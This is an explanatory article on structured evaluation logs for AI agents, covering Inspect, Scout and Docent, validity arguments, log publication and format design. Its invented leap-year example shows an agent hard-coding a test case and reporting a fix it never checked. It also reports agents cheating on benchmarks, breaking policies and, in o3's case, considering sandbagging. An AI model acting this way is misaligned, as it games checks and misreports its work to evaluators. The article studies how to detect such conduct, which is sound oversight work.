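# Structured evaluation logs as data for automated analysis of AI agent behavior

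## What an evaluation log records

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in a loop, choosing each step itself and using tools such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. AI companies, government institutes and university groups test agents by setting them tasks and scoring the results. The software that runs a test can save an evaluation log, a structured file that records the test's settings, what the agent read and wrote, every tool it used, the errors it ran into and its score.

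Log analysis is the practice of treating evaluation logs as data. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) describes it as turning unstructured data into structured data. An evaluation log is already partly structured, so a program can look up the score or count the tool calls directly. But the reason an agent gave up halfway is somewhere in pages of free text, which a person or a model has to read.

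### The parts of an agent evaluation

A task is one problem with defined inputs and a test for success, such as repairing a program, finding a string hidden on a server or changing a customer's flight. A benchmark is a set of tasks with their solutions. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) names the benchmark, the language model under test, the scaffold and the harness.

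A language model only takes in text and produces more text. The scaffold turns it into an agent by supplying the prompts, the tools and the control loop. When the model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output. The harness is the software that runs the whole test. It sets up the computer on which the agent works, starts the agent, grades the result and writes the log. Terminology varies, and Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "agent harness" for the scaffold and "evaluation harness" for the software around it. The guide also notes that a score belongs to the model and the scaffold together, because neither can be tested without the other.

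A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. It is called a sample in Inspect, the open-source evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and an agent run in Docent, an analysis tool from the research lab Transluce. Anthropic calls it a trial, and many papers use the term rollout. Evaluators usually repeat each task because model outputs vary from one attempt to the next. An agent that passes 75 percent of its runs on a task will pass three in a row only about 42 percent of the time, and evaluators could not learn this from a single run. For their worked example, Dubois and colleagues ran each of the 40 hacking puzzles in the Cybench benchmark ten times, for a total of 400 runs.

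A run repeats the same few steps. The scaffold sends the model the instructions and a description of the tools. The model's reply often begins with reasoning and usually includes a request to use a tool, such as running a command or opening a file. The scaffold carries out the request in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain any damage, and adds the result or error message to the history. It then calls the model again with the updated history. This continues until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. According to Kirgis and colleagues, some loops take a handful of calls and others thousands of steps, sometimes with sub-agents.

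The grader comes last. It may be a set of unit tests, a comparison with a known answer, or another language model that follows a rubric (a written procedure for judging the work). Most agent benchmarks grade only the outcome, meaning the state the agent leaves behind. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent's last message tells the customer that the flight is booked. That message is part of the transcript, the ordered record of one run's instructions, model output, tool calls and tool results, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

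An evaluation log contains the transcripts and scores of many runs, along with their metadata, or labelled fields such as the model's name, the task, the time and the amount of text processed. An event is a time-stamped entry for a single occurrence, such as a model call or a tool call.

### One run as structured data

Suppose an agent is asked to fix a function that returns the number of days in a month but gives the wrong answer for leap years. The invented run below has seven events. Their names and most of their fields follow UK AISI's reference page *inspect_ai.event*, though a real Inspect log has many more fields per event.

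```json
{"event": "sample_init", "timestamp": "10:00:00", "sample": {"id": "leap-year", "input": "days_in_month() in dates.py is wrong for leap years. Fix it."}}
{"event": "model", "timestamp": "10:00:02", "model": "model-x", "output": "I will run the tests to see what fails."}
{"event": "tool", "timestamp": "10:00:06", "function": "bash", "arguments": {"cmd": "pytest test_dates.py"}, "result": "1 failed: February 2024, expected 29, got 28"}
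{"event": "model", "timestamp": "10:00:08", "model": "model-x", "output": "The test expects 29 for February 2024. I will return that."}
{"event": "tool", "timestamp": "10:00:12", "function": "edit_file", "arguments": {"file": "dates.py", "insert": "if (year, month) == (2024, 2): return 29"}, "result": "saved"}
{"event": "model", "timestamp": "10:00:14", "model": "model-x", "output": "Fixed. The function now handles leap years."}
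{"event": "score", "timestamp": "10:00:17", "score": {"value": "C", "explanation": "1 of 1 tests passed"}}
```

The "C" in the last line stands for "correct", and in a table of results this run would count as a success like any other.

The score doesn't show whether the agent repaired the function, but the `edit_file` event does. The agent added a special case for February 2024, the only month the test covers, so the function will still be wrong in February 2028. The log has no tool call between the edit and the closing message, which means the agent reported that the function now handles leap years without testing the change.

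The two questions require different kinds of search. A few lines of code could find every run in which no test command follows the last edit, because the log stores event types, function names and times as fields. But a reader has to understand the code and remember what the task asked for to notice that `(2024, 2)` is a dodge.

A person can read a run this short in Inspect's built-in viewer, which shows each run's messages, scoring and metadata in separate tabs. UK AISI's manual page *Log Viewer* calls a careful look at the message history critically important for understanding how well an evaluation is constructed.

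### Why people cannot simply read the logs

Transcript length is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; 100 tokens are roughly 75 English words. One transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, and evaluations produce many transcripts. In a UK AISI study from October 2025, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, nine models attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times each, producing 6,390 transcripts, many of them longer than 10,000 words. If half were that long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need over 2,100 hours to read that half, which is more than a working year.

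Those were short runs by the standards of 2026. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long command-line tasks, 17 models averaged 239 steps, 9.8 million tokens and 89 minutes per run. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), which has 20 large programming tasks, reports an average of 27.2 million tokens per run and a maximum of 877 million.

These totals greatly overstate how much there is to read, because the model takes in the history again at every step and token counts normally include that input each time. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* averages about 41,000 tokens per step. If the history grows evenly and the model re-reads all of it at every step, the finished transcript is about twice that long, or some 80,000 tokens. That is about 60,000 words, which would take a person about four hours to read. This is a rough estimate, and it doesn't hold for the longest runs, where the scaffold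 has to shorten the history to fit it into the model's input.

Stopping agents early keeps transcripts short but changes what the evaluation measures. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8 percent of the tasks in the institute's suite of narrow hacking tasks were solved only after an agent had used 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. The latest models scored higher still with budgets above 100 million. Across hacking and software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs (a power law with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0). A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, however, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

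The largest budgets so far are in *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with the evaluator METR. Agents must rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code. In the paper that introduced the benchmark, they could use 1 billion tokens on most tasks. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, with three attempts at each of 30 tasks. One run on a large task lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. By comparison, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that many existing programming benchmarks cap spending at around $1 to $10 per task, with runs that last minutes or at most hours.

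Besides being long, a transcript full of code, command output and error messages is slow to read, even for an expert. Someone looking for broken tasks may read for hours and find none, so Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Docent*, suspected that many people would not think it worth the effort. Dubois and colleagues assume that nobody will read every transcript in a large set. They advise reading some in full, looking at only the start and end of others, and picking out odd cases, such as successes that took suspiciously few steps.

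### How the tools came about

The UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, released Inspect as open-source software on 10 May 2024. *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (UK government, 2024) presented it as a library for testing what models can do and producing a score. But Inspect also writes a log for every task it evaluates by default (*Log Files*, UK AISI). Groups that adopted Inspect for the scores therefore built up archives of transcripts in a common format. A single log file can be several gigabytes.

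Transluce released a technical preview of Docent on 24 March 2025. Docent used language models to summarise transcripts, search them for a pattern the user described in plain language, and group the results. It could also resume a run from a saved point after the user changed something, to test whether the agent would act differently. Meng and colleagues built it on Inspect's existing formats. People led the investigations at first, but the team expected AI systems to take over more of that work. The version described in Transluce's *Docent Agent* takes over some of it. The user starts it from within a coding assistant such as Claude Code. It queries a database of metadata, uses a language model to read individual transcripts, and writes a report that cites the runs behind each claim.

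Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout with UK AISI, on top of Inspect, and first released it on 11 December 2025 (Meridian Labs, 2026). Its basic unit is the scanner, which labels each transcript for a single feature by matching text patterns or asking a language model. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that a model knows it is being tested, and calls to tools that do not exist. Between January and March 2026, Scout's developers added imports from several commercial monitoring services and from Claude Code session logs, so the same scanners now also work on records of everyday use.

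Written methods for log analysis came after the tools. When Dubois and colleagues published their guide in April 2026, much of the knowledge about log analysis was, by their account, in blog posts and internal reports. The guide sets out seven steps, from defining the purpose of an analysis to using its results, with code for Scout. The team comes from UK AISI, METR, Meridian Labs, several universities and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI adds in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it had advised Scout's developers on features, drawing on its own search for cheating in its evaluations.

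The paper by Kirgis and colleagues, which appeared a month later, makes the general case for log analysis. It shares several authors with the guide, and people from both Meridian Labs and Transluce signed it. Much of the case for log analysis therefore comes from people who build the tools for it, who know the material very well but are hardly neutral about its worth. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (July 2026) tested Scout by having people grade the same transcripts. The scanners were useful for finding weak benchmarks, but they often flagged runs in which the human graders then found nothing wrong.

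## Why a score may need its log, and the objections

A company that buys a coding agent because of its benchmark score assumes three things: that the score reflects what the agent can do, that the agent can do the same in the company's own work, and that it will do so without causing harm. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a pass rate alone supports none of these assumptions, and that an evaluator has to check each one in the log. They read hundreds of logs from public benchmarks and leaderboards, grouped the problems they found, and compared the groups with published reports from other evaluators.

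### Three inferences from a score

Two of the groups matched ideas that measurement theory has had since the 1960s. A benchmark has internal validity if agents that score high are capable and agents that score low are not. A benchmark loses this validity when agents get credit for something other than the skill under test. In SWE-bench, for example, agents have to fix bugs in real codebases. Some agents used git, which stores a project's history, to look at a later version of the code where the bug was already fixed. The tool calls in the log include the git command and the code it returned. To decide whether this was cheating, a reader also needs the instructions, which determine what the agent was allowed to do.

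Scores can also be too low. In the hacking tests described in UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, one agent refused to comply in 10 percent of its attempts, so it could not have scored above 90 percent however skilled it was. Refusals like these are easy to find in the model's messages. Grading errors are harder to find, because the agent may have done everything right. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks from METR, that led to a 16 percent underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reader needs the grader's input, rubric and decision, as well as the agent's work, to catch such a bug.

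External validity is about whether an ability carries over from the benchmark to real use. In March 2026 METR reported that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset of SWE-bench. Many of the rejected patches were hard to read or ignored the project's standards. The relevant part of the log here is the submitted patch, and a maintainer can judge it without knowing how the agent arrived at it. For other failures of external validity the reader does need the rest of the run. If an agent fails because it hits a time limit, the stop condition in the log will say so, and a customer who allows more time may get a better result than the score suggests. (If the benchmark is supposed to measure ability in general, the same time limit is a problem of internal validity. The boundary depends on what the evaluator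 says the score means.)

A high score doesn't show that an agent is safe to deploy if the agent got the right results in an unacceptable way. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which web agents managed code repositories and online shops under a written policy. Nearly 40 percent of the successful runs broke the policy, for example its rules on when the agent needed input from the user. A reader of the log can find these violations by comparing the tool calls with the policy in the instructions. In another case, the evidence was only in the model's reasoning. OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately doing badly on a test of its abilities, then answered honestly. A model that had never considered this would have given the same answer, so no test of the answer could distinguish the two.

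That last case best supports the word "necessary" in the paper's title, provided that the harness saves the reasoning and the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. METR's finding about patches is weaker support because it depended more on expert judgement of the output than on a record of the run.

Some co-authors have a stake in the conclusion beyond Docent and Scout. Marius Hobbhahn is at Apollo Research, which makes a third analysis tool, Revealer. Cozmin Ududec works at UK AISI and had already described in a workshop talk how the institute mines its own transcripts (Ududec, in *Beyond Pass/Fail*). To check its taxonomy, the team compared its categories with reports from METR, Apollo, UK AISI and CAISI, two of which employ co-authors. Organisations that analyse logs will also tend to report the kinds of problems that logs contain. The comparison is therefore good evidence that these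 problems occur, but it provides little evidence about how common they are or whether other methods would have caught them.

### The objections

Because most of the misleading scores come from faulty benchmarks, one could object that evaluators should fix the benchmarks instead of analyzing logs. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found problems in the task setup or grading of many agent benchmarks, and four of them later signed the paper on log analysis. Kirgis and colleagues accept that a perfect benchmark would not need log analysis, but they argue that nobody can build one, because agents keep finding solutions that surprise even careful designers, and longer tasks leave more room for surprises.

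Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, is a good test of this exchange because its maintainers have done both. In May 2026 they released version 2.1, which repairs 28 of the 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Most of the agents they re-tested did better, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1 percent. But repairing individual tasks doesn't help when agents look up solutions on the internet, which had happened on version 2.0. One agent downloaded solutions into a file of notes that it wrote for itself at the start of a run. The maintainers therefore decided to require transcripts for all passing runs and have an AI agent read them. Runs in which the model exploited a loophole score zero, though submitters can challenge the finding.

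The reply to the objection looks right for benchmarks like this one, with public tasks and agents that have internet access. It is weaker for short tasks in a sealed sandbox, where a designer could close most loopholes in advance. Even there, someone has to confirm that the sandbox was sealed. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), which classifies how answers leak into tests, argues that an evaluation can't show it was isolated unless it records whether the boundary held. It accepts transcript review as one form of evidence for isolation.

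Another objection is that only outcomes matter ("a win is a win"). On this view, an agent that finds a shortcut has solved the task, finding shortcuts is a useful ability, and anyone worried about safety can test for that separately. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed if the scaffold, environment or model changed slightly. This answer is convincing for the git example, because when a customer reports a new bug, there is no later version of the code to copy from.

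I find the suggestion of separate safety tests harder to dismiss.

The 40 percent figure for web agents comes from such a test, ST-WebAgentBench, which was built to measure safety and trustworthiness. Some of the harms that pass rates miss are outcomes that nobody graded. When a customer-service agent refunds twice the correct amount, for example, the error is in the final state of the database, and a grader could check for it. Logs are still essential for finding harms that nobody thought to test for, actions that leave no trace in the final state, and reasoning like o3's. A test of whether an agent asked for permission also has to record the agent's actions, so it is itself a log analysis, with its criteria chosen in advance.

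The third objection is that the language models that read the logs also make mistakes, so someone has to evaluate those models, then check that evaluation, and so on without end. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a text is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still read logs competently. They offer no experiment to support this, and in their own case study, about a third of the tasks that GPT-5 flagged as faulty were fine according to the team's manual check.

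People can end the regress by labeling a sample of transcripts by hand and comparing their labels with the model's. The paper recommends this, preferably with transcripts that weren't used to write the rubric. The tolerable amount of error depends on the question. Someone looking for deleted databases will get few flags and can check each one, so the main danger is a missed case. Someone studying whether a habit makes agents more successful also has to worry about false alarms, because both kinds of error can bias the estimate.

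CAISI recommends AI readers because spot checks may miss rare behaviour such as cheating, and encourages evaluators to describe their review methods alongside their results. *Transect* (2026) presents a tool that involves people more closely. It turns a long transcript into a report with links to the source, and shows its classifications beside the agent's reasoning, tool use and harness events so that a reviewer can notice contradictions. Agreement among these signals is weaker evidence than it looks because, as the paper acknowledges, they may not be independent.

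Another objection is that the money spent on reading logs could pay for more runs or more tasks. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a reader goes through the transcript only a few times, whereas the agent had to process its history at every step. Based on the figures for *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, reading a finished transcript ten times would add only about 8 percent to the tokens the run used. The percentage added to the cost is probably higher, since providers often charge less for input that a model has recently processed, such as the agent's history. Cost still limits what evaluators read. The team at Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs many agents on nine benchmarks, had put 2,184 of about 25,000 runs through automated analysis when Kirgis (2025) presented the results in *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*.

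More runs reduce random error, which helps an evaluator decide which of two similar agents is better, but they don't correct an error that recurs in every run. Epoch AI ran the model Yi-34B-Chat 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. It averaged 15 percent, when guessing would give 25 percent. The model had not written its answers in the required format, and another hundred runs would have produced much the same average. Similarly, Princeton University's *HAL* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 77.8 percent with automatic grading and 95.5 percent with manual scoring on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results.

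It therefore makes sense to read some logs before paying for more runs. Kirgis and colleagues go further, saying that close reading of a small set of logs is worth more than additional runs. That depends on there being faults to find, and once an evaluator has fixed the obvious ones, extra runs may well be worth more.

### Publishing the logs

A sceptical outsider can't do any of this without the logs. Kirgis and colleagues want developers and leaderboards to release them by default, with access controls where necessary. They write that developers currently ask the public to trust the benchmark results in model releases without evidence.

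nilenso's *Reference Tables* are an example of what outsiders can learn. They cover 1,460 runs on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of programming tasks, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 319 of 730 tasks and GPT-5 solved 265. GPT-5 never submitted a solution in 107 of its runs, against 12 for Sonnet 4.5. In another 185 runs it submitted something but the harness also recorded an error, such as a timeout or a cost limit, against 75 for Sonnet 4.5. From the scores alone one might conclude that GPT-5 writes worse patches. The logs suggest that part of the gap may come from runs that didn't finish properly, although some of those would have failed anyway.

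The most common worry is contamination. A log contains the test questions and often the answers, and if it ends up in training data, later models may score well from memory. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publication can also help prevent and detect contamination. Developers who know exactly which questions belong to a benchmark can filter them out of their training data, and outsiders can look for suspicious patterns in the answers to individual questions. The paper treats such patterns as a reason to investigate, since they don't prove contamination or rule it out.

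Leaderboards have settled on partly restricting access to their logs. HAL publishes full traces, including every model call, but encrypts them against automated scraping. People can still read them because the decryption script is public. Epoch AI stores the prompt, response and score for every question in the evaluations it runs and displays them in Inspect's log viewer, behind a CAPTCHA. It withholds the logs for the mathematics benchmark MATH Level 5 because of a copyright discussion, and for FrontierMath it shows only ten public questions. Outsiders can check less when a benchmark's owners do more to keep it secret.

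Trade secrets and privacy need other remedies. A transcript can reveal a company's system prompt, its scaffold and its model's reasoning, and records from real use may contain personal data. Kirgis and colleagues propose anonymising the logs and giving approved independent evaluators access to material the public can't read. Developers have accepted similar arrangements. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how the companies use those models internally.

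Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a developer that keeps the inputs from an outside test could learn the questions. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists a commitment that developers will not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of such tests without the evaluator's permission. It also cites Anthropic's statement that external evaluators use a setting under which the company retains no data, so the evaluator may hold the only log.

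Redaction is less advanced. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), which proposes a portable standard for agent evaluation, lists tools for removing personal data as future work. ECP's current release also produces unsigned files that anyone handling them could edit. Planned cryptographic signatures would let an outside evaluator verify which agent and test a result belongs to. Such verification matters wherever the party submitting a log benefits from a high score.

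Restricting access to logs also works only if the access controls are secure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that METR's public transcript viewer inadvertently exposed a way to query the database behind it. A bug could have let outsiders reach unpublished evaluation data, and the database also held sensitive model data that METR had loaded by accident. METR took the interface offline after an independent researcher reported the flaw. Attackers had probed the interface but apparently did not find the bug.

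Releasing logs is becoming normal among leaderboards. SWE-bench takes submissions through public requests that include execution logs, according to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), and SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun to release logs as well. Terminal-Bench's new rule covers only passing runs, which is enough to catch agents that cheated but not agents that failed because of a refusal or a broken tool. Developers' own evaluations remain the larger gap, because their results accompany new models and outsiders usually see only the scores.

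## How log formats are designed

Readers can use a published log to study only what the harness saved. For example, they need time stamps to check whether a slow server lowered a score, and nobody can add missing ones afterwards. Evaluators therefore have to choose a format with later questions in mind. Inspect's format is the most detailed of those compared here, and several other tools can read it.

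### The levels of an Inspect log

Inspect writes one log for each set of tasks it evaluates. Here is an abridged log for the invented leap-year run from the first section:

```json
{
  "version": 2,
  "status": "success",
  "eval": {
    "task": "date-bugs",
    "model": "model-x",
    "config": {"epochs": 1, "token_limit": 500000},
    "revision": {"type": "git", "commit": "4f2a91c", "dirty": false},
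    "packages": {"inspect_ai": "0.3.206"}
  },
  "plan": {"steps": [{"solver": "coding_agent"}]},
  "results": {"total_samples": 1, "completed_samples": 1},
  "stats": {"started_at": "10:00:00", "completed_at": "10:00:17"},
  "samples": [
    {
      "id": "leap-year", "epoch": 1,
      "messages": "(6 messages)",
      "events": "(7 events)",
      "scores": {"unit_tests": {"value": "C", "explanation": "1 of 1 tests passed"}}
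    }
  ]
}
```

Everything outside `samples` is the header. Some of its field names are misleading. The `task` field contains the name of the whole set of tasks, usually a benchmark, and `run_id` identifies the evaluation rather than one agent's attempt.

The `eval` part describes what the evaluators tested and under which conditions. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the reference page for the format, this part records the model and its settings, the dataset, the type of sandbox, and any limits on messages, tokens, time or cost. It also records the versions of the installed software packages and the git commit of the evaluation code. If the `dirty` flag is true, the code had uncommitted changes, so the commit doesn't fully identify what ran. The `plan` part lists the solvers, Inspect's term for the components that produce an answer, including the scaffold.

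Another team can use this information to try to repeat the evaluation. Inspect has a command that extracts the configuration from a log into a file that Inspect can run. The team would still need the same container images, and the provider might have since changed the model that the name refers to.

The header describes the evaluation as it started, but an operator can change some settings while it is running. If someone raises the token limit halfway through, Inspect adds an entry with the new value, the time and the person responsible. Each run also has a field for the token limit that applied to it. Inspect can also send individual calls to a fallback model, so a run listed under one model's name may contain replies from another. A separate field gives the number of fallback calls.

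The `status` field has four possible values: started, success, cancelled and error. "Success" only means that the evaluation finished, so an agent that failed every task would still produce a log with this status.

The `results` part contains the overall scores and records how many runs were planned, how many finished without an error, and how many each scorer did and did not score. These counts matter when some runs break. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 runs and fails 20, and the other 20 break because a server crashes. UK AISI's *inspect log* describes two ways to correct the log. `inspect log exclude` removes the 20 broken runs from the totals, which gives a pass rate of 75 percent. `inspect log zero` gives each broken run the score of an empty attempt, which the evaluator obtains by running the task with a solver that does nothing. If doing nothing earns no credit, the pass rate is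 60 percent. Excluding the runs makes sense if the server crashed at random, but not if the agent caused the crash.

Both commands keep the old score in the log and add the author and reason for the change. Inspect's functions for editing scores and tags do the same. But a program can also load a log, change any field and write the file back without adding an entry to the history. Colleagues can therefore use the history to track corrections, but not to prove that a log from a stranger is genuine.

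### Runs, messages and events

Each entry in `samples` is one run. It has the task's instructions, the target answer, the setup script, the agent's final output and the scores. It also records what happened in two overlapping lists. `messages` contains the conversation's instructions, replies and tool results. `events` is broader and includes model calls, tool calls, scoring and later score edits.

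The difference matters most when the scaffold shortens the agent's history to fit the model's input. Depending on the scaffold, the final message list may still contain text that the model could no longer see, or it may lack text that the model saw earlier. If an agent breaks a rule at step 200, an analyst can't tell from the message list alone whether the agent ignored the rule or didn't have it in its input. The model event for that step contains the input for that call, so the analyst can check whether the rule was still there.

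Along with a score's value, Inspect can save the answer that the scorer extracted from the output, an explanation, and a machine-readable reason if something went wrong. The extracted answer would have helped to expose the formatting problem in Epoch AI's test of Yi-34B-Chat. If the output contains a correct answer but the `answer` field is empty or contains a different one, an analyst knows that the scorer misread the output.

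A score's value can be a number, text, true or false, a list or a set of named values. Evaluators have to convert text such as "C" to a number before they can average it, and Inspect has a function for this. Inspect records NaN ("not a number") for a run that a scorer couldn't grade and leaves the run out of the averages. Web browsers' standard JSON parsers reject NaN, so for tools written in JavaScript, UK AISI recommends a parser that accepts it.

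Logs record errors at several levels. An error recorded in the header stopped the whole evaluation, while one recorded in a run stopped only that run. If Inspect retried a run after an error, the log keeps the earlier error and the events leading up to it, starting from the last model call. A failed tool call doesn't necessarily stop the run, because the agent sees the error message and can carry on. Counting all of these together would mix up network failures with mistyped commands.

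### Reading part of a log

Each model event contains the message history up to that call, so a log that stores every event in full repeats the first message at every step. If all steps are equally long, such a log of an average run on *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* would contain about 120 times as much text as the finished transcript. Since version 0.3.206, Inspect stores each repeated message once, and events refer to it by number. Together with a newer compression method, this made logs of typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller, and UK AISI reports much larger reductions for longer tasks.

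Inspect saves logs in two file types. A `.json` log is plain text that any program can open, but Inspect's viewer can be slow to load one larger than 50 MB. The default type, `.eval`, is a compressed zip archive, typically an eighth the size of the `.json` version. A program can read one run from it without loading the rest. One command converts logs between the two types, and another prints either type as JSON for tools written in other languages.

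Analysts rarely need the whole file at once. They can work through a large archive in stages:

1. Read only the headers, to find the logs with the right model and benchmark.
2. Read the run summaries, which include each run's input, target, scores, token use and any error. This takes orders of magnitude less time than reading the runs in full.
3. Load the selected runs in full, one at a time, and skip any fields that aren't needed.

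A text search of an Inspect log can miss content for two reasons. Summaries cut long metadata strings to about 1,000 characters, so a search of the summaries would miss anything after that point. In the full runs, Inspect moves images and large blocks of text out of the messages and events into attachments elsewhere in the file, leaving references in their place. A search for a password in the events may find nothing because the command output that contained it is in an attachment. Analysts can avoid this second problem by having Inspect restore the attachments when it reads the log.

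Evaluators can also set Inspect to save less. They can leave out images, which can't be recovered later. By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for failed calls and the first few calls to each model. An analyst who suspects that the provider's interface altered a request in the middle of a run needs a log from a run that was set to save every call.

Large evaluations usually write to cloud storage, and Inspect supports Amazon S3, Azure and Hugging Face. Several machines can share one evaluation and write separate partial logs, which Inspect then merges. On S3, a program can have Inspect cancel a write if the log has changed since the program read it. Without that check, two reviewers correcting scores at the same time could overwrite each other's work.

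### Recovering a crashed log

Inspect keeps recent runs in a buffer, a small separate database, before writing them to the log file. If the process crashes, the log file has the status "started" and contains only the runs Inspect had already transferred. The recovery command combines these with the runs in the buffer.

The operator also has to decide what to do with runs that were still in progress. By default, Inspect marks them as cancelled so that a later retry repeats them. The operator can instead have them marked as stopped by the operator, and the recovered log then gets the status "success" if no other runs are missing. A log with that status can therefore contain runs that a crash cut short. UK AISI's documentation warns that many unfinished runs usually point to a systemic failure, such as an outage at the model provider. The operator can set a maximum number of unfinished runs,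 above which Inspect will not finalise the log by marking them as stopped.

When someone retries a failed evaluation, Inspect reuses the completed runs and writes a new log next to the old one. An analyst who then loads the whole folder may count the same runs twice. Reading only logs with the status "success" avoids this. Reuse depends on stable task identifiers. If a dataset has none, Inspect numbers the tasks in order, and it could match an old result to the wrong task if the dataset has been shuffled in a way it doesn't detect.

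### From a hierarchy to tables

Analysts usually want a table for statistics and plots. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* describes four functions that turn a folder of logs into dataframes, which are tables that Python code can filter and summarise. The functions differ in what each row represents.

| Function | One row is | Rows for the leap-year log | Link to the levels above |
|---|---|---|---|
| `evals_df` | one evaluation log | 1 | none needed |
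| `samples_df` | one run | 1 | `eval_id` |
| `messages_df` | one message | 6 | `sample_id`, `eval_id` |
| `events_df` | one event | 7 | `sample_id`, `eval_id` |

The leap-year run has six messages because the score event is not part of the conversation. If one log held all 400 Cybench runs by Dubois and colleagues, `evals_df` would have one row and `samples_df` would have 400. Each puzzle's `id` would appear ten times, with `epoch` running from 1 to 10, and every row would have a different `sample_id`.

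Averaging over the wrong kind of row gives the wrong result. Suppose an agent passes one task in a run of 10 messages and fails another in a run of 90. The pass rate is 50 percent, but if an analyst adds each run's score to its rows in the messages table and averages over those rows, the result is 10 percent. The code runs without an error, but the failed run counts nine times as much as the successful one.

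By default, `samples_df` reads only the run summaries, so it is fast. The messages and events tables require reading the full runs. `events_df` has no default columns because model calls and tool calls have little in common, so the analyst has to choose the columns. For example, a tool event doesn't include the model's name, so anyone comparing how models use tools has to add it from the header. All four tables can go into a database, where shared identifiers connect them.

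Archives that cover several years have gaps. For example, logs from older versions of Inspect lack the number of turns, and summaries written before May 2025 lack token use and running times. Inspect can add the missing summary fields by converting the file, since the information is in the full runs. By default, the table functions stop if a required field is missing. An analyst can instead request a partial table and a list of errors, and should check whether the missing rows all come from the same period or model.

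### How Scout and Docent organise runs

Inspect Scout can read Inspect logs directly or use its own database, in which each row is a transcript. A transcript has a main thread of messages, a list of events, and columns for filtering. Meridian Labs' *Transcript API* lists the standard columns, such as the source, task set, task, repeat number, agent, model, score, time, error and limit. Only an identifier and the messages are essential, according to Meridian Labs' *Transcripts Database*, and users can add any other columns.

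Transluce's *Data Models Overview* describes Docent's hierarchy. A collection is a workspace for one experiment, typically one benchmark. It contains agent runs, and each agent run contains one or more transcripts. A transcript is the sequence of messages from one agent's point of view, so a debate between two agents would be one agent run with two transcripts. Users can attach metadata at every level.

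| | Inspect log | Scout database | Docent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | one file per evaluation | transcripts from any number of sources | collection |
| One attempt at a task | sample | transcript | agent run |
| Conversation | `messages` | main thread in `messages` | one transcript per agent |
| Other occurrences | `events` | `events` | no separate type |
| Settings | fixed fields in the header | standard and free columns | free metadata |
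| Score | typed value with edit history | `score` and `success` columns | `metadata["scores"]`, by convention |

Both tools accept almost any agent's records because they require little. But an import can succeed and still lack the data needed to answer a particular question. In Transluce's example, calculating the average reward per model takes one line of query code if the metadata includes both the reward and the model, and is impossible otherwise. Free-form metadata can also be inconsistent. If one team stores a reward as the number 1 and another as the word "pass", someone has to reconcile them before calculating an average.

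Docent's queries and searches work within a single collection, so researchers comparing two models must either put both sets of runs in the same collection from the start or export the data and join it themselves. Scout's database has a column that records where each transcript came from, so one database can hold both evaluation logs and records from everyday use.

### Converting one run

Transluce's *Ingest via SDK* includes example code that turns an Inspect log into Docent agent runs. Applied to the leap-year run, with the scorer's name adjusted, it would produce roughly this:

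```json
{
  "id": "(assigned by Docent)",
  "transcripts": [{"messages": "(the same 6 messages)"}],
  "metadata": {
    "task_id": "date-bugs",
    "sample_id": "leap-year",
    "epoch_id": 1,
    "model": "model-x",
    "scores": {"correct": true},
    "scoring_metadata": {
      "unit_tests": {"value": "C", "explanation": "1 of 1 tests passed"}
    }
  }
}
```

This version keeps the conversation, including the tool calls, so a reader could still spot the agent's dodge. But it omits the seven events and their times, the package versions, the git commit, the token limit, and the number of tokens used. A reader could not tell how long the agent took between reading the test failure and editing the file, or whether two runs used the same version of the scaffold.

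The scorer's name needs adjusting because the example code, written for a hacking benchmark, looks for a scorer called `includes`. For any other scorer, it leaves `scores` empty and reports no error. It also turns the grade "C" into true and every other value into false, so a run with partial credit would count as a failure. The original value remains under `scoring_metadata`, but a researcher who plots `scores` would not see it.

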